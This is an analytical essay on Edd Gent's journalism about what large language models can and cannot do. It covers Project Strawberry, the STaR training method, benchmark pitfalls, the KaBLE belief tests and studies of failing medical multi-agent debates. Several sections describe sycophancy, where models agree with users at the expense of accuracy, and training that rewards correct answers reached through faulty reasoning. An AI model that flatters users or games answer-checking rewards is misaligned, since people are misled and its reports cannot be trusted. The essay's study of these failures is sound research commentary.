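# Edd Gent's reporting on what large language models can and cannot do

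## Who Edd Gent is and where the reporting appears

Edd Gent is a British freelance journalist who writes about science and technology from Bengaluru, in southern India. His subjects include hypersonic aircraft, quantum computers and large language models (LLMs). LLMs are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Since the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, companies have made large claims for these models, and academics have published many studies in which the models fail. Most readers cannot check this material themselves, so reporters like Gent have to decide how much doubt to attach to each claim.

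Edd Gent's formal training is in reporting. Live Science's biography lists a bachelor's degree in politics and international relations and a senior reporter's qualification from the National Council for the Training of Journalists, which accredits journalism training in Britain. It gives Gent's main interests as "the wackier fringes of computer science, engineering, bioscience and science policy". Space.com's page lists engineering, computing and biology, and the SciDev.Net profile adds a particular interest in where those three fields meet. A writer with this background judges technical claims largely by asking people who know the subject, so the quality of the reporting depends a good deal on whom Gent asks and how faithfully the article reports their answers.

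It also depends on who has commissioned the piece. For IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of a professional body for engineers, Gent writes reported articles with several voices in them. One from 2025, about attempts to make AI models "think" more like people, draws on six researchers and quotes five of them directly. Its harshest line, that today's models are "professional bullshit generators", comes from Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada. (The magazine corrected a quotation from Grossmann on 9 May 2025, without specifying which one.)

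Live Science's list of articles by Edd Gent mixes short news items with explainers and timelines for general readers, such as *What is quantum supremacy?* and *12 game-changing moments in the history of artificial intelligence (AI)*. Six of the seven Gent headlines on Space.com's page also appear at Live Science, so adding the two lists together would count those articles twice.

Gent's biographies also regularly list New Scientist, a British weekly that covers research for a general audience. Tech Wire Asia's page on Gent adds The Economist and the BBC. SingularityHub, a website about emerging technology, also publishes Gent's work. In November 2024, its weekly round-up included Gent's MIT Technology Review article *Why AI Could Eat Quantum Computing's Lunch*. SingularityHub's ownership needs a closer look than that of the other outlets.

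### SingularityHub and its publisher

Singularity University bought SingularityHub in 2012 and calls the site its "news arm", with five to seven articles a week. The futurists Ray Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008. It is a company that sells courses, corporate programmes and speakers, not a university in the ordinary sense. Its name refers to the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. In a press release, Singularity University (2021) announced a new parent structure, Singularity Group, and listed SingularityHub among the group's "owned media platforms".

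Singularity University's main product, *The Singularity Executive Program*, is a five-day program in Mountain View, California, that costs $15,900, excluding travel and hotel. At the advertised average of 120 people, one cohort brings in about $1.9 million before any group discounts. Participants pay to learn what the company calls an "exponential mindset", the habit of expecting technologies to improve at an accelerating rate and planning for it.

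News stories about AI leaping forward, unlike stories about AI stalling, therefore help to sell the course. The appeal of such stories is fairly explicit in the 2021 press release, which advertised "the jaw-dropping narratives of tomorrow" to members. A reader of SingularityHub has reason to examine carefully any article there that describes a breakthrough as near.

That is a reason to check an article, though it falls well short of evidence against it. Nothing in the company's public material shows it steering what Gent writes, and Gent also freelances for magazines that don't sell courses on exponential technology. The company has some use for scepticism too. Its executive programme offers one session on cutting through the hype about self-driving vehicles and another on analysing technology news. Other publishers also have interests of their own. A site funded by advertising needs clicks,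 and that can push a headline in the same direction.

One headline in Gent's list of articles at Live Science is that AI "cracked" the three-body problem, which is to predict how three objects move under one another's gravity, in less than a second. That overstates the result, because the neural network produced fast approximate answers for a restricted version, with three equal masses that start at rest in a single plane. But editors usually write the headlines, so a fair judgement of Gent has to rest on the text of his articles and the research they cover.

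### AI within a wide beat

Gent has written about many subjects besides AI. The lists at Live Science and Space.com contain 20 different headlines in total, and four are clearly about AI: a history, a basic explainer, the three-body story and an item about a machine that solved captchas, the distorted-text puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Three others are about quantum computing. No headline on either list mentions a language model, and ChatGPT appears only in the blurb for the history.

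Twenty headlines are a small sample, the two lists leave out whatever Gent wrote for other outlets, and an article can discuss language models without naming one in its headline. Still, the range of subjects fits the interests that Gent's biographies describe.

Gent came to language models as a generalist. A generalist depends less on good relations with any one AI company than a reporter who covers only AI, and is used to comparing a claim in one field with similar claims in another. But a generalist can also miss technical errors. The 2025 article in IEEE Spectrum, for instance, dates the chain-of-thought technique, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, to work at Google in 2023. Google researchers had published it in January 2022. The error doesn't affect the article's argument, but a specialist would probably have caught it.

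### What a language model does

An LLM handles text as tokens, chunks that are often shorter than a word. Given a string of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the string and runs the network again. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of these steps.

The probabilities come from training, which begins with existing human-written text. James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, told Communications of the ACM that developers had used billions of documents, more or less anything they could find on the public web. The training software hides the next token and has the network assign probabilities to the candidates. If the network gave the true next token a probability *p*, its penalty is −ln *p*, the negative of the natural logarithm.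 A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The software then adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats the process with more text.

That penalty doesn't measure truth. A model can assign a high probability to a false sentence because many people have written it or because it resembles true ones. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, gives this as the reason models still produce hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. Filters and web search reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

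After this stage, a model does little besides continue text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. For several years they also relied on scaling, the use of more parameters, data or computing power, to improve each generation. Gent's 2025 article opens with doubts about whether scaling was still working, and Gent, rather than a quoted source, calls the performance of GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest model, "underwhelming".

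The rest of the article explains how developers went on to build reasoning models. They found that models did much better on mathematics and logic problems when a prompt asked for intermediate steps, and they began to train models directly to produce those steps. They use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. A model produces many chains of thought for a problem, a checker checks the final answers, and the training software rewards the chains that led to good answers.

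Michael Saxon, then a graduate student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Gent that developers train models mostly on mathematics, code and logic puzzles because a machine can verify the answers. Models trained this way tend to treat every question as hard. When Saxon and colleagues set deliberately easy tasks, reasoning models used far more tokens than ordinary LLMs to reach a correct answer, and the extra length sometimes made the results worse. As a simple remedy, the researchers had the model estimate how many tokens it would need, then told it as it went along how many it had left.

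### What a benchmark score shows

Most claims about what large language models can do rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. The score is usually the percentage of right answers. Taken literally, it shows that one model, given one wording of the instructions, got that percentage right.

Even this involves some luck. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Its score on a different 100 questions of the same kind would be somewhat different. The standard error (the typical size of that variation) is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so another model that scores 83 may be no better.

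A larger test fixes that problem, but a model can still do well by recall if its training text included the questions or others very like them. Gent's IEEE Spectrum article describes a study of this by Martha Lewis, who works on AI at the University of Amsterdam. Lewis gave people and models a set of analogy puzzles in their standard form, and both did well. On new variants of the puzzles, the models' scores fell steeply compared with people's. Lewis infers from this drop that the models had probably matched patterns from similar puzzles in their training data. The models were already old (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), and Gent includes Lewis's caution that newer reasoning models might do better.

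Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, had a similar suspicion about tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. They wrote new questions about everyday situations, such as a shopper picking up a sealed packet of crisps that have gone mouldy. They asked models whether the shopper knows about the mould, whether the shopper will buy the packet, and whether buying it would be reasonable. The models did well on the first kind of question and badly on the other two, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

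The same experiment also shows that a benchmark can understate a model's ability. The models performed significantly better when the researchers reminded them of their own answer about what the shopper knew, or told them to take the shopper's awareness into account. A low score may mean that a model lacks a skill, or only that the prompt failed to bring it out, so reports of failure need as much scrutiny as reports of success, though they get it less often.

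A model can't have copied the answer to an unsolved problem from its training text. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT in 2026 to solve Erdős Problem #1196, a 60-year-old question about sets of whole numbers. The model supplied the main logical step, and leading mathematicians verified it. A new test, on which some newer LLMs rank as less intelligent than older ones, prompted the article. The two results are compatible because a solved problem shows that a model can do something at least once, while a benchmark estimates how often it succeeds on a particular kind of task.

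Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a similar conflict. A team at Apple found that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions, and soon afterwards such models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An article covering only one of these results would have given readers a very one-sided picture, even if everything in it was accurate.

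Three episodes tested how Gent handles such claims, each with a different kind of evidence. In 2024, leaks from OpenAI about a project code-named Strawberry suggested a breakthrough in reasoning, but outsiders had no model to test and the company stood to benefit from the rumour. The 2025 studies that found faulty reasoning behind good scores came with methods and numbers, but it was tempting to generalise from the failures of particular models to all models. In October 2026, a researcher made the provocative claim that neural networks are easier to understand than was thought. Other researchers could examine this claim for themselves, but it contradicted what most of the field believed.

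## Reports of a reasoning breakthrough at OpenAI

SingularityHub published Gent's article on OpenAI's Project Strawberry on 19 July 2024, about a week after Reuters broke the story. OpenAI had made no announcement, so Gent relied on reports by Reuters and Bloomberg, both based on information leaked from the company.

### What the leaks contained

Tong and Paul (2024) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’*, that OpenAI wanted models that could plan ahead and browse the web by themselves to do what it called "deep research". They had seen a copy of an internal OpenAI document and spoken to a person familiar with the project. Two other people described demonstrations earlier that year in which a model answered science and maths questions too hard for the products then on sale. Four more had heard OpenAI tell developers and other outsiders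 that much better reasoning was nearly ready for release.

Tong and Paul reported that they couldn't date the document precisely or find out how close Strawberry was to release. The document covered what OpenAI wanted from Strawberry but not how it worked, which their source called a closely kept secret even inside the company. OpenAI's spokesperson replied with a general statement about research and didn't address Strawberry directly.

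Bloomberg reported that, at a staff meeting that same week, OpenAI demonstrated a research project that it claimed had human-like reasoning skills. Reuters could not determine whether this was Strawberry. Bloomberg also obtained OpenAI's five-level scale of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work. As Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) summarised it, company leaders told staff that their systems were at level 1, "chatbots", and "on the cusp" of level 2, "reasoners". OpenAI had devised the scale and rated itself on it, and Axios pointed out that "reasoning" might be as hard to define as AGI.

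Gent mostly contributed judgement. He advised readers to take company leaks "with a pinch of salt", said Strawberry looked like a renamed Q*, and called recent releases incremental, but he acknowledged that OpenAI might have made a real advance.

The point about Q* came from Reuters, but it was a good reason for caution. Reuters had reported in 2023 that people inside OpenAI saw Q* as a breakthrough, and rumours of one circulated shortly before the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, that November. Eight months later the company's newest model was GPT-4o, which handled text and images together but had not brought human-level reasoning. The same unreleased project had now produced two rounds of excited headlines, so the second was weaker evidence of something new than it seemed. The research had not necessarily failed, since eight months is a short time for a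 research project.

Gent also cited a score of 90% on a maths test. The 13 July version of the Reuters story doesn't contain this figure, so it probably came from a later update. Someone could eventually check this score, unlike the claim of "human-like reasoning".

### How the Self-Taught Reasoner works

One of the Reuters sources likened Strawberry to the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a 2022 method that Gent's article describes. Noah Goodman, one of STaR's inventors, told Reuters that it could in theory take language models beyond human-level intelligence. Goodman had no connection with OpenAI and didn't know about Strawberry, so he was talking only about STaR.

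*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to train models to write a chain of thought, which the paper calls a rationale, before each answer. Paying people to write thousands of rationales is expensive, but large sets of questions with only the answers already exist. The method starts with one of these sets and a handful of worked examples, and the model writes the remaining rationales itself.

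For example, a model sees some worked sums, then 47 + 85, and writes out its working from the right-hand column. It might add 7 and 5 to get 12, put down the 2, fail to carry the 1, add 4 and 8 to get 12, and answer 122. The correct answer is 132, so the program discards the attempt and asks again with 132 in the prompt as a hint. This time the model may carry the 1, add 4, 8 and 1 to get 13, and arrive at 132. The program keeps this working but deletes the hint, as if the model had solved the sum without it. If the first attempt had reached 132, the program would have kept that one.

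After many sums, the researchers fine-tune the model on all the working that the program kept. The fine-tuned model tries the questions again and gets more of them right, which provides more working for the next round. Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original model to avoid overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it performs badly on new ones. The process stops when the scores stop improving.

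The hints matter because a model learns nothing from questions it always fails. Without hints, the model in the addition experiments generally had to get good at sums of one length before it made progress on the next, but with hints it learned several lengths at once.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion parameters. At first it got less than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round of STaR with hints raised that to 32%, and after 16 rounds the model scored 89.5% on sums of up to five digits. GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums with no working shown scored 76.3%. The researchers also tested STaR on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and GSM8K, which contains school maths word problems.

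| Method (all with GPT-J) | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a version of GPT-3 that was 30 times larger and fine-tuned on answers alone. But people score 89% on those questions, and the best GSM8K result still left almost nine in ten school problems unsolved. Goodman's idea of going beyond human level was an extrapolation from the method, well beyond these results.

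### Why a right answer can reward bad reasoning

STaR checks the answer and ignores the working. Zelikman and colleagues show that it approximates a form of reinforcement learning, in which each attempt changes the model's parameters in proportion to

1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log *p*(r̂, ŷ | x)

Here x is the question, y the correct answer, and r̂ and ŷ the rationale and answer that the model wrote. The first factor is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The second is the direction of change that makes the model more likely to write the same rationale and answer again. A correct answer therefore reinforces every line of the rationale, including any wrong ones.

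If the model forgets to carry the 1 in 47 + 85 but also adds 4 and 8 to get 13, the mistakes cancel out. The answer is 132, so the program adds the faulty working to the training set. This seldom happens in addition, where Zelikman and colleagues found that wrong working almost always led to a wrong sum. It happens much more often in multiple-choice tests. If a model reasons correctly through 40 of 100 five-option questions and guesses the other 60, it will guess about 12 of them right, so 12 of the 52 rationales that the program keeps, or 23%, are worthless. With yes-or-no questions, the figure would be 30 out of 70, or 43%. The researchers left open the problem of filtering out such rationales.

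Their own examples include a question about where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model explained that an airport is a place where people wait for flights, but concluded that the answer was "train station", which was the answer in the dataset. In this version of the experiment, the training examples included hints, and the model had apparently learned to repeat the hinted answer whatever its reasoning.

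The researchers also tried sampling more varied attempts, instead of using hints, to find better rationales. This produced more right answers with wrong reasoning behind them, and in arithmetic the working eventually became meaningless. STaR is still a standard point of comparison, for example in *EpiCaR* (2026), which describes it as putting accuracy first and often harming calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

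### From Strawberry to o1 and o3

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, eight weeks after Gent's article. The page for an interview with the research team, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, identifies o1 as Strawberry. (Sequoia is an investor in OpenAI.)

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported results for o1-preview and for the stronger o1, which was not yet available. On the 2024 AIME, a hard exam for American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems with one attempt at each, o1-preview 44.6% and o1 74.4%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they scored 60.3%, 85.5% and 94.8% respectively, so the leak was credible if the 90% in Gent's article referred to MATH.

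These were OpenAI's own measurements, but Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* soon reported improvements too. Its writer found it surprisingly hard to devise puzzles that would stump o1, though the model still couldn't solve a few. OpenAI's human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for maths, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing and language tasks.

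The comparison with STaR was also broadly accurate. OpenAI said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, and STaR is a simple approximation of that kind of training. But OpenAI didn't publish its algorithm, and it hid the raw chains of thought from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much o1's training drew on STaR, or check whether the model reached its correct answers through sound reasoning.

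OpenAI took longer to carry out the rest of the leaked plan, releasing an agent that could operate a web browser in January 2025 and a research tool called Deep Research the following month. It had announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024 and reported a score of 96.7% on the 2024 AIME. It released the full o3 model in April 2025.

The leaks were largely accurate, but Gent's caution was still reasonable, because in July 2024 readers had no way to distinguish this leak from one that would come to nothing. The claim that most deserved caution was that OpenAI had reached, or nearly reached, human-level reasoning. OpenAI was more careful in September. It reported that o1 had outscored experts with PhDs on a set of science questions, but added that this didn't make the model more capable than someone with a PhD in every respect.

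Gent's description of recent releases as incremental went out of date fastest. It was fair for GPT-4o, and Axios had taken much the same view that month. But scores on a maths exam then rose almost fivefold within one generation, even for the weaker preview model.

### Gent on scaling

Before o1, AI companies had improved their models mainly by scaling. Gent was covering the funding for this by July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. He noted that Microsoft's announcement focused on Azure, its cloud computing service, while OpenAI's focused on AGI.

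The announcements support Gent's comparison, though the difference is one of emphasis. Microsoft (2019) put "new Azure AI supercomputing technologies" in its headline and mentioned AGI in the line below. OpenAI (2019) put "beneficial AGI" in its headline, but its opening paragraph also named Microsoft as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The comparison shows that Microsoft wanted a prominent customer for its cloud, and OpenAI wanted enough computing power for a platform that, in its words, "will scale to AGI".

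Scaling turned out to matter for reasoning. With STaR, a model learns from answers it got right by reasoning, so it has to get some right first. When Zelikman and colleagues later tried STaR on GPT-2, OpenAI's main language model in 2019, the model was too small to do this even for addition. The training that led to o1 needed the large models that scaling had produced.

By late 2024, the gains from size alone seemed to be shrinking. TechCentral's *Trouble ahead?* (2024), an agency report, said that a huge new OpenAI model called Orion had fallen short of the company's hopes after finishing its first round of training in September, the month o1-preview was released. Axios' *AI's "bigger is better" faith begins to dim* (2024) added that the approach was becoming prohibitively expensive. Like the Strawberry story, the Orion story relied on anonymous sources and proved broadly right. OpenAI released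 Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, the model that Gent called "underwhelming" in IEEE Spectrum. His complaint about incremental progress therefore held up for longer when applied to models that were simply bigger.

OpenAI had meanwhile found other uses for computing power. Its results for o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computation when answering. On the AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and having a separate scoring program choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The last 10 points took more than 15 times as many attempts. Despite the doubts about scaling, progress continued and companies needed no less computing power.

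### Planning and mathematics since 2024

Planning was a large part of what OpenAI wanted from Strawberry, and experts disagreed about whether language models could do it. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, often said that they were incapable of humanlike reasoning. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested GPT-5 and two other models on problems from an international planning competition. Each problem gives a starting situation, a goal and the permitted actions, all in a formal language, and the model has to produce a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. GPT-5 solved about as many of the standard problems as LAMA, a program built specifically for planning. All three models did worse when the researchers replaced meaningful names with meaningless ones, which leaves the logic unchanged. The models planned much better than earlier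 ones, but they still relied partly on familiar words.

The change was larger in mathematics. The 2022 version of STaR had failed at most school problems. The AIME, where o1 did so well, is an exam for teenagers in which each answer is a single number. Research mathematics requires proofs, which are much harder to mark. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) described the mood among mathematicians by then as something close to wonder. That June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to mark answers to a second batch of ten problems. Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reported that four AI systems together earned passing grades on seven of them.

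AI also settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture that Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a set on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Kakaes reported in *Transformation* that, in September, 10,000 AI agents directed by mathematicians at OpenAI found a singularity in the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. This resolved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems, which are some of the most famous in mathematics.

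Nature reported that many of the year's advances came from systems based on general-purpose language models. OpenAI had set out to improve this kind of model with Strawberry, and in July 2024 Reuters still described such models as often failing at tic-tac-toe. Gent was right to leave room for a real advance, although several companies did two more years of work between Strawberry and these results. The Navier-Stokes proof also built on a long programme of human research, and its announcement started an argument over who deserved the credit.

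## Studies that found faulty reasoning behind good scores

The STaR experiments showed in 2022 that a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Gent's earlier 2025 article in IEEE Spectrum, on human-like thinking, also described good scores that hid a weakness. On 2 December 2025, the magazine published *AI's Wrong Answers Are Bad. Its Wrong Reasoning Is Worse*, which covered two larger studies of the problem.

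The article argues that a model's reasoning matters because of how people use it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a date or a boiling point needs only the right answer. But people now also ask about medical symptoms and relationships, and companies sell models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. A tutor has to work out what a pupil has misunderstood before correcting it, and a doctor has to notice when one test result doesn't fit the diagnosis. A mistake in that kind of reasoning can spoil everything that follows. In *MedAgentAudit*, the medical study the article covered, Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add that a diagnosis that is right by luck is no assurance that the next patient will be diagnosed correctly.

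### Facts and beliefs

The other study tested whether models can distinguish what is true from what somebody believes. A team led by James Zou and Mirac Suzgun tested 24 language models on KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation), a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks (Stanford University, 2025). *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) had earlier given detailed results for 15 models.

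The researchers collected 500 true statements from reference works and changed each one slightly to make a false version. They then put all 1,000 statements into 13 question templates. One false statement is that QR codes were invented in the UK in 1994 (they were invented in Japan). If a user asks whether this is true, the model should say no. If the user writes "I believe that" before the statement and asks "Do I believe that?", the model should say yes, because the user has just said so, and it doesn't matter where QR codes were invented. The answer is also yes if the user writes that James believes it and asks whether James does.

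| Model | Does not accept a false statement | Confirms the user's true belief | Confirms the user's false belief | Confirms James's false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.4% | 98.2% | 64.4% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4 | 83.0% | 93.4% | 22.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.8% | 99.0% | 69.0% | 97.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 94.4% | 89.0% | 45.6% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.8% | 96.0% | 83.2% | 88.6% |
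| Average of 15 models | 74.5% | 92.1% | 54.4% | 80.6% |

Each model's score comes from 500 questions, so the standard error is at most about 2 percentage points, and luck can't explain gaps this large. GPT-4 was fairly good at spotting false statements, but when users stated a false belief, it failed nearly four times in five to confirm that they held it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted that someone named James might believe the Chinese government lends dragons to zoos, but not that the user might.

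The questions about James and about the user have the same logical form, so the models could evidently make the necessary inference. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning emphasized factual accuracy so heavily that the models treated a user's false belief as an error to correct.

The published results covered 24 models, including newer ones that did better on average. The newer models acknowledged that a person held a false belief in 95% of third-person cases and 62.6% of first-person cases, compared with 79% and 52.5% for older models. But DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, acknowledged only 14.4% of users' false beliefs, compared with more than 90% of their true ones.

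### Panels of AI doctors

Gu and colleagues studied systems in which several AI agents discuss a medical case. Each agent is typically a language model assigned a role, such as a type of specialist. The agents write opinions and respond to each other, and another agent combines their views into a diagnosis. The researchers ran six of these systems on six sets of medical questions and kept full records of 3,600 discussions.

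The scores depended heavily on the questions. On MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams, a system called ReConcile got 90.25% right. On MedXpertQA, a test of specialist knowledge, ReConcile again came first, but with only 26.80%. The weakest system scored 14.70%, while guessing would give about 10%, since MedXpertQA's text questions have ten options each.

Two annotators then read the records and labelled what had gone wrong. The most common failure, 19.7% of the total, was a shared blind spot, where the underlying model lacked some knowledge and so all its agents agreed on the same mistake. A group improves on its members only if they make different mistakes. If three agents are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time when they err independently, but only 80% when they always err together, which is no better than one agent alone.

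The study's set-up made this more likely. All the agents used DeepSeek-V3.2 on the text questions, although ReConcile was designed for a group of different models. Giving the agents different roles didn't help much, because the supposed specialists often produced similar, generic opinions.

Many discussions also made no progress. In about 10% of the failures that the annotators labelled, the outcome depended entirely on the agents' initial views. Some agents reversed their position without any new evidence, because the system kept no proper memory from one turn to the next. Disagreements that had faded by the end of one round came back at the start of another. In four of the six systems, more than 40% of the key facts in the opening opinions had disappeared by the conclusion.

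More discussion had mixed effects. The share of important conflicts the systems left unaddressed fell from 66% at the end of the first round to 31% by the third. But the rate at which they decided by counting votes, even when the minority had the better argument, rose from 20.7% to 35.1% as discussions went on.

The annotators labeled 5.9% of failures as cases where the majority overruled an agent that was right. A separate audit by an AI model put the figure at 24% to 38% of cases, depending on the system.

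The higher figure is probably inflated. The audit sorted cases by whether a correct or incorrect majority won or lost, with no category for cases in which every agent was wrong from the start. The annotators had found that shared mistakes were the most common failure, so the audit seems to have counted many of them as overruled correct minorities. On MedXpertQA, for example, a system called ColaCare was wrong 83% of the time, and the audit reported an overruled correct minority in 82% of cases. It is unlikely that one of the agents had the right answer in nearly every failure on such a hard test.

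In the audit, a correct minority won over an incorrect majority in only 0.4% to 2.3% of cases, depending on the system. In 68.6% of the successes, all the agents had been right from the beginning. The systems' good scores therefore came mostly from the underlying model and very little from the debate.

### Possible causes and remedies

The IEEE Spectrum article attributes the problem partly to rewarding reasoning models for final answers that software can check. Nobody has an equally easy way to check whether a model has correctly identified what a patient believes or evaluated a colleague's objection fairly.

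The link to training is plausible, but neither study tested it. It also can't fully explain the KaBLE results, since GPT-4 and Llama 2 had the same difficulty with users' false beliefs and came out before companies trained models this way. DeepSeek R1's very low score fits the explanation better, but R1 differs from the other models in many ways, so its score doesn't show that the reward caused the failure.

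The article also gives sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, as a possible cause. Developers fine-tune models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. This training makes models more likely to agree with users, whether or not the users are right. A sycophantic model might also defer to other agents in a medical discussion.

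KaBLE provides a partial check for sycophancy. Some questions ask only whether a statement is true, while others first mention that the user believes it. A sycophantic model should accept more false statements when the user believes them. On average, the 15 models accepted slightly fewer. They avoided this error 77.4% of the time when the user stated a belief and 74.5% when the user didn't. When models refused to confirm a false belief, they were contradicting the user, which is nearly the opposite of sycophancy.

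GPT-4o accepted about 9% of false statements when asked about them directly, but about 22% when the user claimed to know they were true. The increase might be sycophancy, or the model may have taken the user's premise at face value, since nobody can know something false. Agreement among the medical agents is also ambiguous, because copies of one model will often agree without any pressure to do so. Sycophancy may matter more in long conversations, which KaBLE doesn't test.

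One proposed remedy is CollabLLM, a training method that simulates how the rest of a conversation might go and rewards a reply according to how well the whole conversation serves the user. A clarifying question may earn nothing by itself but a large reward if it leads to a better result later. This rewards a model for finding out what the user wants and believes, though the method's success depends on how realistic the simulated users are.

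Medical discussions are harder to improve. Developers could train models on records of doctors debating difficult cases, but those records would be expensive to produce. Gu and colleagues propose software that monitors a discussion and interrupts it when it starts to fail. Using different underlying models for the agents might also make them less likely to miss the same things, at least where their training doesn't have the same gaps.

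### Bad reasoning or unusual questions?

KaBLE grades only the choice between yes, no and "undeterminable", so any claim about a model's reasoning is an inference from the pattern of its answers. The best objection to that inference is that people rarely tell a chatbot what they believe and then ask whether they believe it. A model could reasonably interpret such a question as a clumsy request to check the fact, in which case a correction would be more useful than a yes.

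Some of the results support this objection. In one task, the researchers told models that James believed a statement and Mary didn't, then asked about James. Including the irrelevant sentence about Mary raised scores on false beliefs by 11.7 percentage points once they excluded one outlying model. Suzgun and colleagues think that repeating "believe" may have made the purpose of the question clearer. The extra sentence probably didn't teach models the difference between belief and fact, which suggests they already had some grasp of it.

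Scores also depend on which answers count as correct. One task states that James knows that Mary knows a fact, and asks whether James knows it. He does, because Mary couldn't know it unless it were true. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0% when only "yes" counted as correct, and 100% when "undeterminable" counted as well.

But the objection doesn't explain why models answered much more reliably about James's beliefs than about the user's. "Does James believe that?" is just as odd a question after someone has said that he does. The most likely explanation is that most models could separate belief from fact, but their habit of correcting users often interfered with their answers. That is still a serious fault in a tutor or counsellor, though a narrower one than being unable to understand beliefs.

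The medical study comes closer to supporting the headline because the researchers examined the discussions themselves. The missing facts and unexplained changes of mind in those discussions are stronger evidence than the fall from 90% to 27%, which could just mean that the models didn't know enough specialist medicine.

Even so, the measures of good discussion didn't match the scores closely. ReConcile left 82% of important conflicts unaddressed, more than any other system, but scored highest on both MedQA and MedXpertQA. HealthcareAgent lost the fewest key facts, about 11%, but had the worst MedQA score, 65.6%. ReConcile may have reached its answers through bad reasoning, as the article's argument would suggest, or the measures may have missed whatever made the answers right.

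Some of those measures may be unreliable. The AI auditor was a version of DeepSeek-V3.2, the same model that powered most of the agents, so it may have missed the same errors they did. It also flagged more than 70% of outputs for neglecting the most urgent diagnosis. On PubMedQA it flagged at least 95% of every system's outputs, but that dataset asks yes-or-no questions about research abstracts, which usually don't involve a patient in danger.

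Neither study tested the headline's claim that faulty reasoning is worse than wrong answers. To do so, researchers would have to compare the harm each causes among real patients or pupils. Both studies used benchmark questions, which Gu and colleagues acknowledge may not capture the ambiguity and missing information of real medical cases. They also warn that leading proprietary models might fail in different ways.

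### Newer models in 2026

The dispute continued as the models improved. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the research, found that significant failures persisted even in seemingly simple situations. It distinguishes three kinds: fundamental failures, which come from the models' design and affect many tasks; weaknesses in particular fields; and inconsistent answers to slightly different questions. The gap KaBLE found between how models handle "I believe" and "James believes" looks most like inconsistency, which further training might fix without a new kind of model.

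The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, took the survey as evidence that reasoning remained one of the core problems of language models, including those sold as reasoning models. A survey of failures is good evidence that a problem exists but a poor guide to how common it is, because the researchers went looking for failures. The survey also inevitably includes older models, and the mathematical results of the same year show that newer ones could sometimes sustain long, original arguments.

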